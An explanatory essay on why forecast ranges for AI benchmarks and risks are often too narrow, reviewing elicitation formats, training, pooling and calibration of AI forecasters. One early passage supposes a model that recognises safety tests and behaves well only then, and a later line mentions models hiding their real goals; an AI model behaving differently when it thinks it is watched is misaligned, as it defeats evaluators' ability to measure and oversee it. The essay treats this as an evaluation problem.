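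*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with AI companies' figures for internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations, and the companies measured different tasks, so these ratios don't mean that METR's measurements are wrong by that much. They do indicate how wrong someone could be if they treated a benchmark horizon as a forecast for ordinary research work, an error that no confidence interval for the benchmark would reflect.

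A model may also recognise safety tests as tests. Suppose it recognises 270 of the 300 and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is 9.5% instead of 1%. If it recognises all 300, the tests give no upper bound on that rate.

Finally, the benchmark can contain errors. If a grader overlooks half of all harmful answers, 300 clean results support an upper bound of about 2% on the rate of harmful answers, instead of the usual 1%. Faulty tasks can make models look less capable than they are. If 2% of the tasks in a suite are impossible, no model can score above 98%, and an evaluator would find no task length that models complete 99% of the time. This is one reason METR doesn't report a 99% horizon.

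### The cost of the wrong width

In the earlier example, a developer's safeguards become inadequate if a model scores above some threshold, say 50%, on a test of hacking skill. An evaluator might forecast a score of 40% with a 90% interval of 35% to 45%. If the evaluator's uncertainty follows a bell curve, that interval implies a standard deviation of 3.04 points. The threshold is 3.3 standard deviations above the forecast, so the implied chance of exceeding it is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

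Suppose the range should have been 2.5 times as wide, which is close to what a hit rate of one in two would imply. The 90% interval becomes 27.5% to 52.5%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold is 9.4%. The best guess is still 40%, but exceeding the threshold is nearly 190 times as likely as under the narrow range. If being unprepared would cost the developer 100 times as much as preparing, it should prepare whenever the chance is above 1%. It would therefore prepare if it used the wider range, but not if it used the narrow one.

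Even when a 90% interval is correct, the chance of a score far outside it depends on the shape of the error distribution. If errors follow the *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, the original interval of 35% to 45% leaves a 0.9% chance of a score above 50%, about 18 times the chance under a normal distribution. Evaluators who care about a threshold should give the probability of crossing it as well as a range.

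Ranges that are too wide also cause problems. An evaluator with a 90% interval of 15% to 65% puts the chance of a score above 50% at about 26%. If the original range was right, the developer will delay a release or pay for safeguards against something with a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening. Cotra similarly complains that METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours makes it hard to tell one level of ability from another.

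An evaluator can sometimes narrow such a range with other evidence. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was high because METR had too few long tasks. METR did not think it reflected the model's real ability, and said it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours, based on its experience with the model and the model's other benchmark results. Using that evidence was reasonable, but narrowing a range by judgment brings back the risk of overprecision.

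## Which ways of asking produce better ranges?

The way a question is asked affects how wide a range people give. Soll and Klayman asked people about facts such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight, and found that overconfidence varied greatly between question formats. Formats are worth studying because an organisation that collects forecasts can rewrite its questions in an afternoon, but can't give its evaluators the daily feedback that weather forecasters get.

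### Asking for the two ends separately

People usually ask for a whole range at once, as in "Give a range that you are 80% sure contains the score." Soll and Klayman instead asked for a number that people were 90% sure the answer was above, then for a number they were 90% sure it was below. Together the two numbers form an 80% interval. Soll and Klayman suggest that people who answer two questions search their memory twice and so find more varied evidence.

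The split reduced overconfidence modestly. Ranges in their experiments were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval that narrow contains the truth 39% of the time. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter version by Teigen and Jørgensen, in which one group gave only lower ends and another gave only upper ends. The resulting ranges were wider than those of people who gave both ends.

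Asking for the two ends of a range separately takes almost no extra effort, but it can't be relied on to fix ranges that are far too narrow. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) had 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the temperature a month ahead. Their 90% intervals contained the actual temperature 73.8% of the time, whether they gave the interval directly or gave its two ends in separate answers. The finance chiefs described earlier also gave their low and high figures separately, and most of their ranges still missed.

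In some procedures for collecting expert judgments, experts must also give the ends of the range before their best guess, so that they don't anchor on the guess. The order seems to matter little. Mandel and colleagues randomly varied it for questions such as what percentage of stuffed animals are teddy bears, and found no effect on calibration. Putting the best guess last didn't reliably make it more accurate either. Soll and Klayman had also found that hit rates were the same whether people gave a middle estimate first, last or in between.

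### Judging a range instead of producing one

People are better at judging a range than at producing one. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when participants estimated the probability that a range they were given contained the answer.

Haran and colleagues describe how Winman, Hansson and Juslin turned this into a method in which people never have to name either end of a range. Suppose an evaluator needs a 90% interval for a benchmark score. A computer shows the range 35% to 45%, and the evaluator puts the chance that it contains the score at 50%. That is below 90%, so the computer shows a wider range, 25% to 55%, and the evaluator says 80%. The evaluator gives the next range, 20% to 60%, a 90% chance, so the computer stops.

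Ranges from this procedure were less overprecise than ranges that people produced directly. But the improvement disappeared when the same people went back to an ordinary format, so the procedure didn't teach them to produce better ranges. *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh and Begg, 2018) reports that some overconfidence remains when people judge ranges, and a 2016 experiment found only a limited benefit when participants judged ranges they had produced themselves. Having someone else judge the ranges is probably better.

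Welsh and Begg developed a method in which evaluators make no direct estimates. Someone else picks a starting range that is much too wide, such as 0% to 100%. A computer then repeatedly draws two values at random, and the evaluator chooses which is closer to the truth and rates how sure they are. An evaluator who is certain that the score will be closer to 30% than to 70% has ruled out every score above 50%, so those scores are removed from the range. The final range is what remains after all the choices.

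Welsh and Begg's method has people start from absurd values and work inwards. The idea is that they will stop at the outer edge of what they think possible, whereas people who work outwards from a best guess tend to stop too early. In four experiments, Welsh and Begg compared this method with eight others that required direct estimates. It greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses, which few other formats do.

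### The four-step question

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let people choose their own confidence level. Their procedure asks for

1. the lowest realistic value,
2. the highest realistic value,
3. a best guess, and
4. how confident the person is that the range contains the truth.

In the more common three-point version, people give the same three numbers, but for a confidence level set in advance, such as 80%. The fourth step uses people's partial awareness that their ranges are too narrow.

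When people choose their own confidence levels, their ranges can't be compared until someone converts them to a common level. Suppose an evaluator gives a low of 30%, a high of 55%, a best guess of 40% and a confidence of 70%. The simplest way to get a 90% interval is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which gives about 27% to 59%. If errors follow a bell curve, the right multiplier is 1.59, and the interval becomes 24% to 64%. Neither conversion can correct an error in the stated confidence. If such ranges contain the truth only half the time, the 90% interval should run from about 16% to 77%, again assuming a bell curve.

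Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested these formats on working experts. In two studies, 21 and then 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious diseases, and in a third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time. The researchers call this a substantial improvement on earlier research, but the earlier studies used different people and questions.

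Comparing the formats with each other is a fairer test. In the second and third studies, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the three-point version did. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be very large or close to zero.

A simpler alternative is to ask everyone for a lower confidence level. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. An organisation could therefore ask for 70% intervals and widen them to 90% itself. If errors follow a bell curve, a 70% interval of 32% to 48% becomes a 90% interval of about 27% to 53%. The widened interval will still be too narrow if large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, as they were in Bailey's physics data.

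### Dividing the outcomes into bins

Haran and colleagues proposed a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). It divides all possible outcomes into bins, and the person gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. A computer then calculates the range from these probabilities. The person has to consider extreme outcomes, even if only to give them a probability of zero.

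Suppose an evaluator fills in these bins for a model's next benchmark score:

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 3% |
| 20 to 40 | 20% |
| 40 to 60 | 45% |
| 60 to 80 | 25% |
| 80 to 100 | 7% |

Haran and colleagues' calculation starts with the most probable bin, 40 to 60, and keeps adding the more probable neighbouring bin until the total reaches 90%. Adding 60 to 80 brings the total to 70%, and adding 20 to 40 brings it to exactly 90%, so the interval is 20 to 80. If the total had still been below 90%, the computer would have added part of another bin.

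That interval leaves a 3% chance below it and a 7% chance above it. The interval score rewards a slightly different 90% interval, with 5% on each side. Assume that probability is spread evenly within each bin. The bottom of this second interval excludes the 3% in the first bin and 2 of the 20 percentage points in the second, so it falls a tenth of the way through that bin, at 22. The top includes 2 of the 7 points in the last bin, so it falls at about 86. Someone who publishes ranges calculated from bins should therefore explain which calculation they used.

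Bins also help evaluators who care about a threshold. If a developer's safeguards become inadequate at a score of 80, the form shows the chance of exceeding that score, which is 7%. Evaluators could not get this probability from a range alone.

Haran and colleagues compared the method with ordinary 90% intervals in three experiments.

| Question | Participants | Hit rate, ordinary intervals | Hit rate, intervals from bins |
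|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 116 | 29.2% | 73.9% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54.3% | 76.9% |

Overprecision disappeared only in the first experiment. The two temperature experiments are also weaker evidence than the third, which covered 16 presidents spread across the twentieth century. In each temperature experiment, the actual temperatures fell within a span of less than 10 degrees Fahrenheit, so participants were predicting nearly the same number. Only 24 people in the second experiment gave ordinary intervals.

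In all three experiments, the midpoints of the intervals from bins were no closer to the truth than those of ordinary intervals, so better guesses don't explain the higher hit rates. In the third experiment, the intervals from bins were twice as wide on average, at 36.3 years compared with 18.2.

Smaller bins led to narrower ranges in the second experiment, where different groups saw bins of 5, 10 or 20 degrees. People with twenty bins gave some probability to an average of 6.4 of them, compared with 4.2 for people with ten, but the extra bins didn't make up for the smaller size. An evaluator's beliefs about the weather, or about a model, presumably don't depend on the size of the bins, so an organisation that wants to compare forecasts from one year to the next should keep the bins the same.

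The outermost bins need particular care. Haran and colleagues describe a calculator on the website of the mortgage company Freddie Mac that rejected any forecast of falling house prices. Average American house prices kept falling from spring 2007 to early 2010, by as much as 12% in a year. Benchmark scores have natural limits, but quantities such as company revenue or METR's time horizons have no maximum, so their top bin has to be open-ended. If an evaluator puts 10% in a bin labelled "more than 100 hours", the top of a 90% interval with 5% on each side lies somewhere in that bin, but the form doesn't record where.

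### Do bins make people less overconfident?

Hu and Simmons (2023) pose the most serious challenge to SPIES in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* They point out that Haran and colleagues compared ranges people stated with ranges a computer calculated from bins. People may feel they should assign some probability to most of the bins, even those they consider impossible, which would widen their calculated ranges without making them any less confident.

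Putting even a little probability in bins that the evaluator considers impossible can make the calculated interval much too wide. Suppose an evaluator is certain that a score will fall between 40 and 60 and thinks every score in that bin is equally likely. Their true 90% interval is 18 points wide. If they put 3% in each of the other four bins because they feel they should, the calculated interval runs from about 33 to 67, nearly twice as wide.

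Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence the same way for everyone. Participants made a best guess, such as how many points an American football team would score. They were then randomly assigned to fill in bins, give a 90% interval or, in most experiments, do neither. Everyone then rated their confidence and estimated the chance that their guess was close to the truth, usually within five points. In one experiment, they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on their guess. The ten preregistered experiments had 11,157 participants in total.

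Filling in bins usually increased participants' confidence and never significantly reduced it, although Hu and Simmons had expected a reduction. In the second experiment, participants' guesses were within five points of the result 37.7% of the time, but on average they put the chance of being that close at 60.5%. Those who had filled in bins put it about 4 percentage points higher than those who had gone straight to the confidence questions. Participants were overconfident in every group of every experiment, so the extra confidence made their calibration worse.

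The order of the questions didn't explain this. In the third experiment, people who filled in bins before making a best guess were also more confident than those who never saw any bins. Most participants put more than half of their probability in the three bins nearest their guess. Hu and Simmons think seeing this pattern on the form reassures people that they were right.

Their last two experiments support that explanation. Participants predicted basketball scores, and some ticked the bins that might contain the answer without assigning probabilities. Ticking had no clear effect, but assigning probabilities raised people's estimates of their own accuracy by about 5 points, whether or not they had ticked the possible bins first. More than 60% of the people who did both tasks gave probability to bins they had just left unticked, as one would expect from Hu and Simmons' criticism of the earlier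 experiments.

In a cleaner test, Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce Haran and colleagues' finding that people give wider ordinary intervals after using bins. In the presidents experiment, people who had used bins first later gave ordinary intervals averaging 20.8 years instead of 15.6, which suggested that using bins had taught them to consider more possibilities.

These large experiments are strong evidence that filling in bins doesn't make people less confident. However, the effects are small and shrank as participants made more predictions. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, not experts. An evaluator who fills in the same form every month might respond differently.

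In most of Hu and Simmons's comparisons, the 90% intervals calculated from bins were wider than the ones people stated, as Haran and colleagues had found, so the experiments don't show that bins produce worse ranges. An organisation that needs a range can still use bins, but it shouldn't then ask "How sure are you of your best guess?" and rely on the answer.

*Elicitations of Confidence* (Campbell, 2024), a dissertation supervised by Don Moore, who helped develop SPIES, offers a partial reply. Participants decided, for example, which of two pictures contained more dots. Some divided 100% between the two pictures, while others picked one and then said how confident they were. As in Hu and Simmons' work, people who assigned probabilities to every option were more confident in their favourite, averaging 71% compared with 55% for the others in one study of 247 students.

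Campbell traced most of this gap to answers that made no sense. In that study, people who picked first reported less than 50% confidence in their own choice in 31% of answers, which with only two options implies that the other was more likely. When Campbell removed such answers, the gap disappeared in three of the four preregistered studies. The students in that study were also right about 80% of the time, so the more confident group was better calibrated.

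This explains little of what Hu and Simmons found. Someone who sees a 40% chance that their guess is within five points of a football score isn't being illogical, and everyone in those experiments answered the same confidence questions. Only their first experiment asked people to choose between two outcomes, and the bins made no clear difference in that one. Campbell's results are better evidence that the way researchers ask about confidence can make it look too low as well as too high. Even if bins do no harm, they don't eliminate overconfidence, since Soll and colleagues' participants also filled in bins and were still too confident.

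### Listing reasons against

Forecasters can also write down why they might be wrong before they state their confidence. Haran and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which participants chose between two answers and were less confident when they first had to consider evidence against their choice. Participants didn't give ranges, and as explained earlier, this design can't separate overprecision from overestimation.

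The results for ranges are weaker. In the 2016 experiment that Welsh and Begg describe, showing people values outside their first range had only a small effect on its width. Telling people about overconfidence, or urging them to widen their ranges, also does little. Hu and Simmons asked football and survey participants for a second- and third-best guess, hoping to make them doubt their first, but this made them slightly more confident in it.

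In two exploratory studies, Hu and Simmons asked people why their confidence had changed after they filled in bins. Many who had become less confident said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't considered before. Those who had become more confident mostly said that their own prediction now looked more likely or that the alternatives looked implausible. Hu and Simmons conclude that considering other outcomes isn't enough, and that a method may have to convince people that those outcomes are more likely than they thought.

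This suggests asking AI evaluators what could cause a different score, instead of what other scores are possible. "The developer may give the model twice as long to work on each problem, which added 15 points last time" is harder to dismiss than "The model might score 70%," and it shows which end of the range to move and roughly how far.

### Wider ranges and better scores

Any method that widens ranges will raise the hit rate, even if the extra width has nothing to do with what people know. A fairer comparison uses the interval score, which penalizes wider ranges. Haran and colleagues report hit rates and widths but not interval scores, though their figures allow a rough estimate.

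In the presidents experiment, using bins widened the average interval by 18.1 years and reduced the share of misses from 45.7% to 23.1%. Because the score penalizes misses 20 to 1, the intervals from bins scored better as long as the typical miss was more than about 4 years, assuming misses were equally large in both formats. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the break-even point was about 3 degrees. Misses that large seem likely when people guess the dates of presidents or next month's weather, so the extra width was probably worthwhile.

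Wider ranges aren't always better. In AI Digest's survey, the ordinary 80% intervals for benchmark scores were already about the right width, so a way of asking that widened them would have made them too wide and probably worsened respondents' forecasting scores. The same method might have helped on the revenue question, where far more of the ranges missed the true value.

Forecasters have already used several of these formats for AI questions. Hypermind and Metaculus collected full probability distributions, the Forecasting Research Institute usually asked its panel for three percentiles, and Carlini asked for 90% intervals directly. Their results can't show which format is best, because the people, questions and years differed.

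An organisation could learn more by randomly assigning its evaluators different forms for the same benchmark questions and comparing each form's average interval score. It would need to do this for several years, because the form that produces the widest ranges will probably score best in a year when one breakthrough raises every benchmark result, but probably not in a year without such a breakthrough.

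## Do training, pooling and AI assistance improve ranges?

Besides changing its questions, an organisation can train its evaluators, combine several people's ranges, or widen ranges after people have given them. It can also ask an AI system for help, although AI systems are often overconfident too.

### Training and feedback

The largest test of training comes from the geopolitical forecasting competition described earlier. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned 2,860 forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave some people in both conditions an hour of training. The training warned them about overconfidence and taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and use statistical models where they could. Trainees also took a quiz, said how sure they were of their answers and then learned how accurate they had been.

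| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, and the benefit lasted for the whole forecasting year. But these people weren't very overconfident to begin with, and the gain of 2.3 points is about a quarter of the standard deviation between forecasters. In all four groups, accuracy also dropped off among forecasts made with near-total certainty, so training didn't prevent the most extreme mistakes.

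Mellers et al. (2014) found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together improved both calibration and the ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't, so the training did more than make people cautious. Over the competition's four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters. Experience alone helped less, since people in their third year were about as well calibrated as people in their first.

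All of these forecasts were probabilities of events. The most relevant test for ranges is Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. Before and after the course, they gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 large cities and answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger.

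The course taught analysts to test each end of a range with an imaginary bet. Suppose an evaluator's range for a benchmark score is 35% to 45%. They can choose between winning $1,000 if the score is below 45% and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a 95% chance. If they prefer the wheel, they think the score is less than 95% likely to be below 45%, and should raise the top of the range. The course also told analysts to start with extremely wide ranges, and to imagine their answer was wrong and explain why. The analysts took six practice tests and got feedback on each.

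The analysts' ranges improved a lot. Their calibration error fell by 1.05 standard deviations, and the published averages imply their hit rate rose from around 40% to a little over 70%, still well short of 90%. The study had no untrained comparison group. Most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course, so the study can't show how long the improvement lasts.

On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it. The analysts who improved most on ranges were no more likely than the others to improve on true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident and didn't make them better at judging how confident to be.

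Lower confidence helps people whose ranges are much too narrow, as these analysts' were, but the same course could harm people whose ranges are already about right. An organisation should therefore measure its evaluators' hit rates before it buys training.

Automated feedback seems to work similarly. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) gave people individual feedback on their predictions about baseball games and a simplified form of blackjack. The feedback lowered confidence, and in the blackjack experiment this reduced overconfidence and improved calibration.

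The effect of training on overconfidence depends on the kind of feedback. In an earlier experiment reported in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence. Teaching them about the subject made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also more overconfident. An evaluator who reads more about AI may likewise become both more accurate and more overprecise.

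### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

Nobody can train evaluators on the AI systems of two years from now, so training is useful only if it carries over to new questions. The evidence on this is mixed. Moore and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people had 45 minutes of training and 22 test sessions of an hour each. This practice helped, but the benefit faded and carried over only partly to other tasks.

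More recent results are somewhat better. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) found that less than 30 minutes with an app modestly reduced overconfidence, and its exploratory results suggest that the gain carried over to other topics. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* also reports gains beyond the task people had practised. But its participants quickly judged simple images and learned almost immediately whether they were right, which is very different from predicting how an AI agent will fail.

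The geopolitical competition is probably the strongest evidence that training carries over to new topics, because its lessons were general and the questions ranged from the election of a pope to North Korean nuclear tests. Training seems less likely to carry over to a different kind of answer, since it didn't for Kelly and Mandel's analysts even when both tasks were about city populations. People who evaluate AI give both probabilities and ranges, so they should practise both. None of these studies trained people to forecast AI.

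### Weighting experts by their record

An organisation that can't make every evaluator well calibrated can still give more weight to those who are. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method for this. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for perhaps ten quantities that the organiser knows and the expert doesn't. These percentiles divide the possible answers into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if the expert is calibrated.

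To measure how far an expert departs from this, the organiser calculates

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where *N* is the number of test questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in each part and *p* is the share that should have. The expert's calibration score is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large.

Suppose that, of ten true values, 1, 4, 4 and 1 fall in the four parts of Ana's ranges, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 fall in the four parts of Ben's. Ana's 90% intervals contain eight of the values and Ben's contain four. The formula gives 0.9 for Ana and 15.0 for Ben, which correspond to calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.0018. The method then multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are. This measure rises only with the logarithm of how narrow the ranges are, so Ben cannot realistically make up for a calibration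 score 460 times lower than Ana's.

Cooke's method therefore comes close to ignoring badly overprecise experts, however confident they sound. Its weakness is that ten questions are a small sample. If two more answers had fallen outside Ana's ranges, one above and one below, her score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.10. Some of her weight is therefore due to luck. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such weights beat a plain average on new questions.

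For AI evaluators, the test questions could be about results that a laboratory has measured but not published. The questions should cover several models and kinds of test, because if all ten results came from one surprisingly good model, the method would mostly reward evaluators who happened to be optimistic about that model.

### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

Another approach, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), lets experts learn from one another over two rounds. Experts first answer alone, usually with the four-step question described in the previous section. A facilitator then shows them everyone's answers without names, and they discuss why the answers differ. Each expert then privately gives a second set of answers, which the facilitator combines.

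Discussion is a good way to catch misunderstandings. For example, the panel's Millennium Prize forecasts would have been easier to interpret if Dan Mayland had told the other members about the Clay Mathematics Institute's waiting period before they answered.

Discussion can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer. Moore and colleagues' teams were more accurate than people who worked alone, but without training, teamwork reduced overconfidence by too little to be statistically reliable. Conditions were also favourable, since team members communicated only online and didn't have to reach a consensus. The biology forecasters had seen one another's forecasts before they predicted the repeat of Active Site's trial, and their answers were too close together to serve as a range.

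### Averaging ranges or pooling distributions

The method used to combine experts' ranges can change the result more than the experts' training does. Suppose one evaluator gives a 90% interval of 30 to 40 for a benchmark score and another gives 50 to 60. The obvious approach is to average the low ends and the high ends, which gives 40 to 50. If errors follow a bell curve, that range has a standard deviation of about 3 points, the same as each evaluator's own range, so it doesn't reflect the disagreement between them.

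The combined forecast is a very odd summary of the two evaluators' beliefs. It gives a 90% chance that the score is between 40 and 50, but both evaluators think that is very unlikely. The first gave only about a 5% chance that the score is above 40, and the second gave only about a 5% chance that it is below 50.

Averaging the two evaluators' probability distributions preserves their disagreement. The averaged distribution has a standard deviation of about 10 points and a 90% interval from about 31 to 59.

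Averaging the ends isn't always wrong, because the truth often does lie between two people's guesses. Which method is better depends on how much of the evaluators' error is shared. Suppose a large group is forecasting a score. One error, with a standard deviation of 12 points, affects everyone, perhaps because nobody knows about a new training method. Each evaluator also makes a separate error with a standard deviation of 9 points. An individual's total error then has a standard deviation of 15 (since 12² + 9² = 15²), while the separate errors cancel out in the group's average and leave 12. If every evaluator is overprecise and gives a range that implies a standard deviation of only 6, the results are:

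| Forecast | Standard deviation it implies | Actual standard deviation of error | Hit rate of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 6 | 15 | 49% |
| Average of the ends | 6 | 12 | 59% |
| Pooled distribution | 10.8 | 12 | 86% |

Pooling fixes most of the problem here because the disagreement between evaluators reflects some of the uncertainty that each of them left out. If the evaluators had been calibrated, with ranges that implied a standard deviation of 15, both methods would have produced ranges that were too wide, with hit rates of about 96% for averaging the ends and 98% for pooling. Pooling is therefore safer for a group that is probably overprecise, but unnecessary for one with a good record.

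Averaged probabilities of events can have the opposite problem and be too cautious. Moore and colleagues mention that their project's statisticians pushed the group's average probabilities towards 0% or 100%. If several forecasters each have different evidence that an event will happen, the group should be more confident than its average member. The same adjustment could make a group overconfident if its members had all read the same news.

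### Correcting ranges with past results

Pooling can't reveal an error that everyone shares, because nobody disagrees about it. An organisation with past forecasts can still detect such errors and widen future ranges to allow for them. For each old range, it divides the distance between the midpoint and the outcome by half the range's width. A ratio above 1 means the outcome fell outside the range, and a ratio of 2 means the range needed to be twice as wide.

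With nine old forecasts, the organisation can multiply the width of the next range by the largest of the nine ratios. If the new forecast is of the same kind as the old ones, its own ratio has a 1-in-10 chance of being the largest of all ten, so the corrected range has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. If the largest old ratio was 2.2, a range of 35 to 45 becomes 29 to 51. This method is a form of conformal prediction, and it works however the errors are distributed.

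The guarantee fails if the new forecast isn't like the old ones, which is a real danger in AI. Ranges based on years of steady progress will be too narrow in a year when progress speeds up. The correction also assumes that evaluators don't change how they answer. If an evaluator has just learned to give wider ranges and the organisation still applies the old multiplier, the corrected ranges will be too wide. Evaluators who know that the organisation will widen their ranges may start giving narrower ones.

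The equivalent correction for a probability changes its odds. If someone's 90% forecasts come true only 75% of the time, their odds of 9 to 1 should be 3 to 1, which is the square root. Taking the square root of all their odds would also turn 99% into about 91% and leave 50% unchanged. *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* reports a correction of this general kind for people judging whether images showed a type of white blood cell. The correction greatly changed their calibration but hardly affected their accuracy, which was 68.7% before and 68.2% after.

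### Expert panels in AI risk assessment

AI risk researchers have begun to use expert panels for quantities that nobody can measure directly. In models of cyberattacks, experts estimate each step that leads to harm. Other researchers ask how confident people should be in each claim of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. These panels need good ranges because a risk model combines many estimates, and overprecision in each carries through to the result.

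Suppose a model of AI-assisted cybercrime multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the share of attempts that succeed and the damage from each success. Experts are 90% sure that their estimate of each figure is within a factor of 3 of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the final estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 9. But if the experts' ranges contain the truth only half the time, that factor rises to about 200. A developer who thought losses were unlikely to exceed $90 million would then have to consider losses of $2 billion.

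Safety cases have a similar problem. If an argument depends on five independent claims and experts are 95% sure of each, there is a 77% chance that all five are true. If the experts are as overconfident as the geopolitical forecasters, who were right 90% of the time when 95% sure, the chance falls to 59%. Cooke's method could help panels of these experts if they had suitable test questions, but it's hard to find questions that have known answers and resemble "Is this model hiding its real goals?"

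### How good are AI models' own forecasts?

AI forecasters are now an alternative to a human panel. The best comparison with people comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets.

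The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the change in questions. For the market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters did worse than if they had copied that price, and that none reliably beat it. Superforecasters didn't reliably beat it either, so parity on these questions may partly mean that both are good at staying close to the market price.

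*FutureEval spring results* reported that professional forecasters still beat the bots in a Metaculus tournament where 31% of the questions had numeric answers. By November, however, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

AI progress is an exception. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Adding an AI forecaster to a human panel therefore may not provide an independent opinion about AI progress.

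ForecastBench had asked only for probabilities, and the institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ranges by giving 11 models 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The models could search articles published before the answers were known. No model's 90% intervals contained the correct answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst at 61.5%.

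Assuming a bell curve, the best model's ranges needed to be about 1.3 times as wide and the worst model's about 1.9 times. These hit rates are higher than those in most laboratory studies of people, but the questions were different and the models could look things up. Like Yaniv and Foster's participants, the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth. Most models had hit rates above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000, so a user might trust their ranges more for benchmark percentages than for company revenues.

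Newer models generally had better hit rates than older ones from the same company, and there is other evidence that the problem can shrink. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to guess how long a person would live and how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. They calculated the true chance from official life tables. Six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence, compared with a true chance of 52.8%. Five models trained to reason before answering averaged 53.5% confidence, compared with a true chance of 54.2%.

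An average can hide errors in both directions. When a guess had to be within one year of the person's age at death, the 11 models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. On easier versions they tended to be underconfident. People show the same pattern. A model that is well calibrated on easy tests may therefore still be overconfident about the difficult cases that matter most for safety.

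A model can also be badly wrong about its own abilities. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each before starting work. The researchers removed 13 unsuitable problems. For the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%).

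Solving nine open problems is a remarkable result, but the forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.351 instead of 0.25. This may be partly because the model chose the problems. Anyone who searches a large field for problems that look solvable will tend to find ones whose difficulty they have underestimated.

The forecasts were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). The forecasts were far too high, but their order was informative, so this is a good case for rescaling.

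### Can AI make people better calibrated?

People might learn calibration by watching how confident an AI system is. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices, who judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show a type associated with cancer. They first judged 100 images, learning the answer after each one. They then practised with an AI system, seeing its prediction after each judgment, and took a final test without the AI or any feedback.

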